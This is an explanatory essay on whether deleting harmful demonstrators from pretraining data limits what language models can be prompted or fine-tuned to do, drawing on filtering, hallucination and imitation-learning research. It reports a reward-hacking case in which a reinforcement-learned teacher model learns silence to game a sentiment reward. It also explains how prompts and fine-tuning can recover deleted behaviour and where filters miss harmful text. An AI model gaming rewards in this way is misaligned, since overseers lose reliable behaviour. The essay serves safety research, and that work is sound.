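# Removing harmful demonstrators from imitation data and the behavior that remains possible

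## The argument for deleting harmful demonstrators

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. The recordings can be of human drivers steering and braking. They can also be text, in which case the action to copy is the next word the writer chose. The model is called an imitation learner, and the people or other sources behind the recordings are its demonstrators. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, whether or not any human would have taken them.

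Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin as imitation learners. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token the author wrote more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a recipe or a forum argument. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen data set.

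Pretraining teaches a model to imitate bad text along with good. Korbak, Shi and colleagues noted in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) that internet text includes falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code. A natural remedy is to filter the data before training, deleting documents that nobody would want the model to imitate. How much this helps is disputed. Filtering might reduce what anyone can get the model to do, or it might only change what the model does when nobody is trying to elicit something else.

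In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to train a model from scratch on its archive of a million letters by all sorts of people. A thousand of the letters are blackmail. The developer finds and deletes all of them before training, although no real search would be that thorough. Can the trained model write a blackmail letter?

### The ceiling argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation learning probably won't cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they think very few who did would then accept everyone's death. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human, whereas training pushes it to be hard to tell from one. This generalizes to a ceiling argument: an imitator does only what some human in its data would do, so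 it can behave no worse than the worst human in the data.

Cohen and Hutter had earlier proved a version of this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. These requests quickly become rare. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability stays under a bound when the imitator acts instead. This guarantee doesn't apply to a language model, which learns from a fixed dataset and has no demonstrator to ask. The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator, so an imitator of a blackmailer can satisfy it and still blackmail people.

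One critic of the informal argument, replying to Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so the absence of such takeovers is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. He still expected imitators to be safe because they would be weak. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a different worry, that a model that imitates human decisions well has probably learned something like human planning but may not have learned it exactly. For example, the human might plan a limited distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and the people in the data visibly don't take over the world just to make sure they finish a task. That seems right for a well-trained predictor but is less clear for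 one halfway through training.

According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all the leading language models are reinforcement learners, with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. The ceiling argument therefore applies directly to base models and only loosely to the products that companies build from them.

### The criminals in the data

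Even if a model trained by imitation behaves no worse than the people it imitates, it could still do serious harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that humans are agents whose goals are not always benign, and that a language model learns to predict every type of human in its training text. Fraudsters, abusers and murderers have all left writing behind. The paper adds that the concern is greater when the AI has more reach than the people it imitates, for instance because it can act at great scale and speed over the internet. A model with a blackmailer's habits could threaten far more people than a human blackmailer could.

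None of this contradicts Cohen and Hutter's claim, which is about extinction. Ordinary crime is far less harmful than that, and a model that writes a competent blackmail letter is accurately imitating a person who would write one.

The proposed repair is to choose the demonstrators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) attributes the safety of imitation to the model trying to produce only the outputs of "safe humans", and deleting harmful demonstrators looks like a direct way to arrange that. Deleting the blackmailers from the archive lowers the limit on the model's harmful behavior to what the worst remaining correspondent would do. The paper also describes a drawback of all imitation, filtered or not, which is that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it copies.

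### What deletion does on paper

The archive is a mixture of demonstrators, and one line of notation captures it:

p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

Here x is a letter, pᵢ(x) is the probability that demonstrator i would write it, and wᵢ is the demonstrator's weight, which is its share of the archive. The weights add up to 1. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a language model in this form. The components can be the sources of its training text, though other choices are possible.

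Count the blackmail letters as sources of their own, and put them in a group H with combined weight W = 0.001. Deletion sets the weights in H to zero and divides all the others by what remains:

wᵢ′ = 0 for i in H, and wᵢ′ = wᵢ / (1 − W) for every other i

Each remaining weight grows by about a tenth of a percent, and the weights keep their proportions to one another. With real data, rescaling means refilling the dataset after the deletion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which trained language models from scratch while varying only the text about AI systems, replaced the documents it filtered out with random draws from those it kept.

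A change of a tenth of a percent hardly looks worth the trouble. The reason to bother is that prompts change the weights. When the model receives an opening text s, the weight of each component shifts by Bayes' rule:

wᵢ(s) = wᵢ pᵢ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(s)

In the unfiltered archive, the odds that a letter is blackmail start at 1 to 999. Suppose someone writes an opening in which each sentence is ten times more likely to appear in a blackmail letter than in any other kind. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1 in favor of blackmail. If the initial weight on blackmail were a thousand times smaller, the writer would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds. If the initial weight were exactly zero, it would stay zero however many such sentences were added.

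Wolf and colleagues proved that if a model contains an ill-behaved component with any positive weight, and that component is sufficiently distinguishable from the rest, then some prompt makes the model behave about as badly as the component does. The probability of bad output rises with the prompt's length. They were writing mainly about fine-tuning methods that make bad behavior rare without eliminating it, but their theorem is also the best argument for deletion, which reduces the component's weight to zero.

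### Deleting an author and deleting a behavior

The trouble is that the zero belongs to a source, and the thing to prevent is a behavior. Let B be the set of all texts that would work as blackmail. After deletion their total probability is

p′(B) = Σ wᵢ′ pᵢ(B), summed over every i outside H

which is zero only if no remaining correspondent would ever put such a text on paper. Some of them would. A victim copies the demand into a letter to her sister. A solicitor explains to a client how these schemes usually go. A novelist sends his publisher a chapter with a blackmail letter in it, rather better written than most real ones. Even the blackmailers are still in the archive, since the developer deleted their blackmail and kept the letters they wrote to their mothers.

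The mathematics of Wolf and colleagues allows for this. Their well-behaved component is only better *on average* than the whole, and nothing prevents anyone from splitting it again into a better and a worse part. If the quoted and invented threats form a part that is bad enough and distinct enough, the theorem applies to that part too, from a smaller starting weight. (All this concerns the mixture itself. A trained model only approximates it, and may give some probability to letters that the mixture rules out.)

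A base model also learns characters who never wrote anything, so a filter has no documents of theirs to find. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the word persona for a character that a model learns to simulate, whether it comes from real people, fictional characters or AI systems. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. Producing that continuation requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

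Sometimes a description of a behavior is enough for a model to produce it. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. The model could presumably write German already, so the description only taught it when to use that ability. Still, a solicitor's account of how blackmailers behave is the same kind of description.

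Cohen and Hutter separately consider an imitator that is writing a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it to the end. They argue that the story would not take over the real world, because the human author being imitated does not know how to do that. This argument is persuasive for world takeover, but it does not rule out blackmail. A novelist does know how to write a blackmail letter, and a fictional letter would work if someone put a real name on it and sent it.

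### Three claims about filtering

"Filtering works" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

The argument can mean that filtering changes default behavior. We could check this by prompting the letters model with "Dear Sir" ten thousand times and counting the threats. A model that matched the unfiltered archive would produce about ten, and the filtered one should produce fewer. *Alignment Pretraining* uses the term "alignment prior" for a quantity of this kind, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws from when the text casts it as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant.

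The argument for deleting harmful demonstrators can mean that filtering reduces the range of behavior that prompts can elicit. To test this, the tester writes half a blackmail letter and asks the model for the rest, or pastes in three complete letters and asks for a fourth. A low count of blackmail letters from the prompt "Dear Sir" is weak evidence that the range has shrunk, as the arithmetic of the five sentences shows.

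Or it can mean that filtering shrinks what fine-tuning can reach within a stated budget. Without a budget the claim is false, because anybody who puts the thousand deleted letters back and trains for long enough will recover more or less the original model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that stands in for knowledge useful to weapon makers. They report that their models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) on 300 million tokens of such text. They concede that this isn't much computing and that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They put more hope in the scarcity of good data, and note that the datasets and tests they worked with had cost their makers over $200,000. Blackmail data isn't scarce in this way, since one person could write fifty serviceable letters in an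 afternoon.

One of the claims can also be true of a model when the other is false. The filtered models that resisted fine-tuning could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt.

Blackmail is a propensity, a tendency to act in a certain way that requires no rare facts. Hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts or procedures that are needed to cause serious harm and appear in few documents. In the archive, it might be a handful of letters in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. If we delete those letters, the other writers are unlikely to supply the missing quantities, but many people who have never blackmailed anyone know how a threat sounds. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, for much the same reason, that filtering can build robust safeguards against hazardous knowledge but not against propensities.

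## How harmful text is found and removed, and how much gets through

Unlike the archive in the letters example, real training data is too large for anyone to read. The web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered held about 410 million documents. A person who judged one document every second, day and night, would need thirteen years to finish. Developers therefore filter the documents with programs, which make mistakes.

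### One pipeline, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues started from a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as proxies for biological-weapons knowledge. A language model went through about 15,000 of them and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary prose. The researchers kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a larger set that also contained harmless biology. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

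The first stage of the pipeline is a plain text search. A document with fewer than two blocklisted terms stays in the training set without further checks. In pretraining, 91.58% of documents passed this way.

The other 8.42% of documents go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The pipeline deletes a document if its score reaches a threshold that the developer picks. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one chunk that reaches the threshold is enough to delete the whole document. At a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline deleted 0.94% of pretraining documents. For their main two-stage filter, the researchers chose 0.0105, which deletes any document with about a 1% or greater estimated chance of being harmful. This filter removed about 5% of the documents in a shorter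 second phase of training, which used more scientific text. Their strictest version skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents.

Deletion shrinks the dataset, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass of the remaining data to give every model the same 550 billion tokens. In the second phase, they also replaced deleted documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science about the same, whereas random replacements would have swapped biology papers for text on almost any subject.

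The version of filtering that used the most computation added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed for training, and about half of that went into generating examples for the classifier. Filtering added proportionally more when measured by time. It occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, while training took 128 of them about five days.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful text that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged text that is harmful. The blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set.

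The recall figure applies mainly to scientific papers and to versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. One test set also included ordinary web documents, but the researchers took these from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it was almost certain to catch them. A web page that explains the same material in everyday words might contain none of the blocklist's 6,178 terms, and the test could not measure how many such pages there are.

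The precision figure also overstates performance, because more than a third of the test documents were harmful and the share on the web is far smaller. If about 0.94% of web documents are harmful, which is the share the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5, only one in nine of the documents the blocklist flagged was harmful.

### Other ways to choose what goes

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents to test classifiers on, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones.

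The candidate filters ranged from a simple match against a list of names to a large model that judged each document against written rules. Another used a "canary" model specialized in harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The large model had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94.

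The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried using it only as a second step after the small classifier. This two-step filter did worse than the small classifier alone, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. They ended up using the small classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. This threshold can't be compared with the 0.0105 used by O'Brien and colleagues because each classifier scores documents on its own scale.

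Both teams delete whole documents, which is awkward when the harmful part is short. With the blackmail victim's letter to her sister, a document filter either loses the whole letter or keeps the demand she copied. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried two versions:

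- In *loss masking*, the flagged tokens stay in the text and the model can use them as context, but training no longer makes those tokens more probable.
- In *removal*, a marker meaning "hidden" also replaces each flagged token, so the model never gets the original. The price is a text with holes in it.

Labels for single tokens are hard to get, so Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activity so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be removed whole. A small classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.894.

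The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but its task was easier. In a comparison of filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, the token filter damaged medical prediction as much as the document filter did but harmed biology less.

All these filters select text by what it is about. Influence functions instead start from the model's behavior and estimate how much the probability of a given output would change if one training example counted slightly more. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used them to trace toxic output back to training text.

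The plain version hardly worked. Deleting the top-scoring tenth of the data reduced toxicity by 10% at most, and the high-scoring documents were full of ordinary words like "the". Coalson and colleagues then scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless output. They selected about 2% of tokens in this way and changed what training does with them. If F is the set of flagged tokens, loss masking minimizes

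L = −Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over every j outside F

and IF-GUIDE adds a penalty:

L′ = L + λ Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over every j in F

With λ = 1, the value used, training lowers the probability of flagged tokens and raises the probability of the rest. Strictly speaking, this is no longer filtering, because the harmful text stays in the training set.

Scoring is also slow. A billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one processor, even with a small model used in place of the large one. At that rate, scoring O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion tokens would take about 4,100 processor-hours, roughly a quarter of the processor time they used for training.

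### How much gets through

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a 500-billion-token dataset is harmful, and that a filter removes 95% of the harmful text and wrongly deletes 2% of the harmless text. A developer would be pleased with such a filter.

| | Harmful tokens | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5 billion | 495 billion |
| Deleted | 4.75 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Left | 250 million | 485.1 billion |

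Two of every three deleted tokens were harmless. Harmful text now makes up about 0.05% of the data, following the general formula

share left = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

where h is the harmful share at the start, r the recall and f the rate of wrong deletions.

Reducing harmful text to 0.05% of the data is a twentyfold drop, which is large for default behavior but matters less for prompting. If each sentence shifts the odds tenfold, as assumed for the letters archive, the person writing the prompt needs only one or two extra sentences to offset the drop. The remaining 250 million tokens are also a lot of text in absolute terms, nearly as much as the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to train the missing biology back into their models.

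A developer can lower the classifier's threshold to remove more harmful text, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found this worthwhile with a poor classifier if the model was large enough to learn the harmless material from what was left. They also flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to test the effect of errors. The first few errors did the most damage, and after a certain point, more errors made little difference.

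The worked example treats all harmful tokens as interchangeable. If the filter misses a random 5% of them, every kind of harmful text becomes about twenty times rarer. But a filter with 95% recall could also catch every open threat and miss every polite one, in which case polite threats would be no rarer than before.

### What filters miss

Real filters miss some kinds of text more than others, such as text in languages they weren't built for. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus using a blocklist drawn from English-language papers. That blocklist would often match the names of viruses and genes in other languages, but not everyday descriptions.

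Filtering out whole documents can leave fragments of the unwanted text in the ones that remain, and a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on English documents but still picked up some basic French that people could elicit, apparently from short French quotations in those documents.

Filtering also works less well on harm expressed in polite language. Coalson and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on data from which a toxicity classifier had removed the worst examples. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and checked whether any was toxic. Filtering reduced the rate of openly toxic results by 40%, but the rate of implicitly toxic ones by only 27%. Filtering with a word list instead of a classifier reduced these rates by 24% and 19%.

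Implicit toxicity here includes stereotypes, manipulation and contempt disguised as a joke. The toxicity classifier did worse on these, probably because it had been trained mostly on explicit examples. Irony is especially difficult to detect because the words may be friendly, and a reader has to know who is speaking to whom.

Blocklists can miss blackmail in particular, because a competent blackmailer has good reason to be polite. For example, the threat "It would be such a pity if your wife were to hear of this" contains no word that belongs on a blocklist.

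### What filters delete by mistake

The 2% of harmless text in the worked example is an average too, and some people lose more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected five samples of about 100,000 English web documents each and found the mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then ran seven filters that developers have used, and compared how much each removed for four groups. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans. Some of their results, as the share of text removed:

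| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most. That holds for most filters aimed at toxic text, though Perspective affects the groups almost equally. Filters for general quality, such as the one that keeps documents resembling Wikipedia, remove more text about men. Origin has no consistent effect.

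The overall shift is also small. Women made up about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering with the Shutterstock list and, by these percentages, would make up about 21.2% afterward. The filter adds much less imbalance than was already on the web.

Still, the study counts only people notable enough for a database entry, and it looks at who the text is about, not who wrote it. For dialects, Stranisci and Hardmeier rely on earlier studies. One found that filters meant to keep only English can exclude people who write non-standard varieties of it. Another found that filtering C4, a widely used web corpus, was associated with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

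A word list almost inevitably makes such errors because it can't distinguish using a word from quoting it. It flags a woman's account of the abuse she received as well as the abuse itself. Among the developers in the survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out the makers of the Dolma corpus for checking their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time. The makers of C4 released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could examine what was removed. Later reports often describe filtering in only a sentence or two. Google's report on its Gemma models, for instance, mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but gives no further detail. The survey lists ten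 models whose reports mention no such filtering, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and an early Claude.

By 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. In their post, Chen and colleagues give more detail about classifiers and thresholds, but they describe an experiment and don't say whether Anthropic trained any released model this way.

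Filtering training data for safety now seems to be common. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most frontier labs do a basic form of it. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* listed it as one of five current safeguard practices, along with post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluations.

Some secrecy is defensible. A list of the documents that a weapons filter removed would give anyone who wanted to build a weapon a reading list, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution while publishing their code and models. That risk doesn't justify withholding the share of text removed or the filter's estimated recall. Without those two numbers, outsiders can't repeat even the rough 250-million-token calculation for a commercial model.

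## The probability a trained model gives to text unlike its training data

Suppose a filter removes every text of some harmful kind from the dataset, along with every source that might have produced one, including the novelist and the solicitor in the letters example. Let A be the set of all texts of that kind, and let p′ be the distribution behind the filtered data. Then p′(A) = 0, so A lies outside the *support* of p′, which is the set of texts that p′ gives more than zero probability. But training produces a model, q, that only approximates p′, and q(A) is not zero.

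### Why the model can't assign zero

A language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model turns token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets some probability. Even a token that scores 30 points below the favorite can get about one ten-trillionth of the favorite's probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue similarly that a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a falsehood. The useful question is how often it will do so, and the same is true of harmful behavior whose demonstrators were removed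 from the training data.

Developers can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero by sampling only from the most probable ones. However, this does not stop a model from writing a threat when the opening of the text makes a threat the likely continuation.

A different architecture could allow zero probabilities, but training would still discourage them. The archive is a tiny sample of the letters its correspondents could have written, and a new letter from any of them would almost certainly differ from every letter in it. A model that gave zero probability to everything outside the archive would have infinite loss on that new letter. To avoid this, the model has to give some probability to letters outside the archive, which include the deleted ones.

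*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation assuming the training data contain no errors, which is mathematically the same as a perfect filter. It lists some models that would still avoid errors. One answers "I don't know" to everything, another recites random training examples, and a third matches p′ exactly. Reciting and declining to answer are poor ways to model language, and an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data.

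### How much can leak

The training loss does put a limit on q(A). Pretraining minimizes the average of −log q(x) over the data, and the part of this that a better model could remove is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p′‖q) = Σ p′(x) log [p′(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over texts that p′ can produce, none of which is in A. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

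−KL(p′‖q) = Σ p′(x) log [q(x) / p′(x)] ≤ log Σ q(x) ≤ log (1 − q(A))

and rearranging gives

q(A) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p′‖q))

No better bound is possible from the divergence alone, because the two sides of the bound are equal when q scales down every probability in p′ by the same factor and assigns the remaining probability to A.

The bound is useful only when the divergence over a whole document is small. Loss is usually measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token would be a close fit to real text, but it adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token document.

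| Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess loss per 1,000 tokens (nats) | Upper bound on q(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At 0.01 nats per token, the bound allows almost every document the model writes to be in A. No one expects this of a real model, whose excess loss probably comes mostly from misjudging ordinary words, but the loss alone can't rule it out. Developers also don't know the excess loss exactly, because the loss they measure includes the unpredictability of the text itself, and nobody knows exactly how large that part is.

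Small leaks also add up over a document. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance, at each token, of taking a step that leads into A. Over 1,000 tokens the chance is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. If the archive's letters were that long, one letter in a thousand would be blackmail, which is the rate before the developer deleted anything. A leak of this size would add about a millionth of a nat per token to the loss, far too little for anyone to notice.

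### Contexts the filtered data never produces

The divergence for a whole document is a sum over its tokens:

KL(p′‖q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p′(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ) ]

The expectation E averages over openings drawn from p′, so the bound describes how the model continues ordinary text. Rare openings contribute little to this average. If an opening begins one document in 10,000, the divergence after it can be up to 10,000 times the overall figure. A model with a total excess of 0.001 nats per document, the last row of the table, could therefore have a divergence of 10 nats after that opening, which brings the bound there back to 0.99995.

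The training loss gives no weight to openings that p′ never produces, such as half a blackmail letter, so it places no limit on what the model writes next. People who want the deleted behavior will choose such openings, and a prompt can greatly increase a small probability.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on reinforcement learning, point out that training an imitator reliably makes only KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small. The reverse, KL(imitator‖demonstrator), is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to something the demonstrator would never do. Suppose the demonstrator never blackmails anyone, and the imitator does so once in a million letters. A product trained to stay close to the imitator could copy it exactly. KL(product‖imitator) would then be zero and KL(demonstrator‖imitator) would be about a millionth of a nat, but KL(product‖demonstrator)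 would be infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would have trouble in new situations. Their Bayesian imitator starts with every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. The proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrator well and adds a clause that changes its behavior after an event that has never happened before.

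For the letters, the clause might be "and after the first letter dated later than any in the archive, make threats". The altered program fits the archive exactly as well as the original, so no amount of blackmail-free data lowers its weight relative to the original. Only its added length does. Each extra bit halves its weight, so a 20-bit clause leaves it with about a millionth of the original's weight.

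More data helps in one way, because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely slow, since the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

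A weight of one in a million hardly affects what the imitator does on its own. But an optimizer can amplify the altered behavior if doing so increases its reward, and this adds about 14 nats of divergence only once over the whole episode. Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the model played a teacher, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped its divergence from the original model at 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

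The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and their silence was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. A behavior that fits within 10 nats has a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 or more under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teaching conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

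That is a judgment about the data, since the paper gives no count of such conversations. Silence is also about the simplest behavior there is, while a coherent blackmail letter takes a much longer description. The theorem applies to an idealized learner that nobody can build, as the paper acknowledges. In a new situation, an imitator still lacks the evidence to rule out behavior that was deleted from its data, because filtering removes evidence that people do a thing without adding evidence that they never would.

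### An imitator that can reach zero

The online imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* does better because it can decline to act. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by Bayes' rule. Going down the list from the heaviest, it keeps each candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight so far. For each action a it then uses the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives:

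π(a) = min πₖ(a), taken over the candidates k that it kept

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates the imitator kept, the minimum is zero for any action the demonstrator would never take. This also holds in unfamiliar situations, where the candidates' predictions differ more and the imitator asks for help more often.

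Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their method with a travel agent who answers four yes-or-no questions about what restaurant each of three clients would like tonight. The imitator considers about half a million candidate models of her, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. At one point, the candidates still under consideration gave a particular set of answers probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit.

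The proven guarantees are much weaker than this performance. One theorem bounds the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the bound for the travel agent is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem that keeps unlikely events unlikely is similarly loose. With the same numbers, it limits an event's probability only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below 1 divided by a number with more than twenty quadrillion digits. That threshold is effectively zero, so in practice the theorem covers only behavior that the demonstrator would never show.

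The guarantee covers a deleted behavior only if its assumptions hold. The true demonstrator has to be on the list of candidates, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. The developer also has to set α well below the true model's starting weight, but can only estimate that weight. And the recipients of the letters must react the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator wrote them.

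A model trained on an archive could refuse to write when it would otherwise ask for help. It might refuse very often, since in the extreme case the minimum is zero for every action. Cohen and colleagues recommend this kind of imitator as the starting point for reinforcement learning, but they say that how to approximate one practically is an open question. The strongest positive result in this area therefore applies to imitators built in a way that developers don't use, and its zeros come from abstention, which filtering alone doesn't provide.

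### Guessing at facts that were never seen

Work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods, gives lower bounds on the probability that a model puts on texts its training data rule out.

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule would reveal. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it makes with a given probability turn up in natural text about that often. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for new facts, and since it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, most of the reserve goes to falsehoods. Their simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

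hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

where M is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of true facts and H the number of false alternatives. The bound also requires that no unseen fact be far more likely than the others. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical pressure for facts that the data repeat or that follow a rule, such as arithmetic.

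Kalai and colleagues later generalized this to errors of any kind. If V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with p′(E) = 0, then

q(E) ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose we classify a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as invalid otherwise. Here c is the rate at which this rule misclassifies texts from an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

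The bound does not show that a filtered model must leak, because it becomes uninformative when the deleted set A replaces E. Harmless letters vastly outnumber blackmail letters, whereas errors vastly outnumber truths when the question is somebody's birthday. The middle term, |V|/|A|, is therefore far greater than 1, which makes the right-hand side negative. Taking E to be everything the filtered data rule out would keep the bound informative, but it would not show what share of the errors is blackmail rather than bad spelling.

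The theory is encouraging for hazardous knowledge. Suppose the chemist's deleted letters contained five independent quantities, each with 365 equally plausible values, like a birthday. A model that never saw them can only guess, and its chance of getting all five right is about 1 in 6.5 trillion, so any recipe it hallucinates will almost certainly be wrong. This protection weakens to the extent that the quantities follow from chemistry the model did learn.

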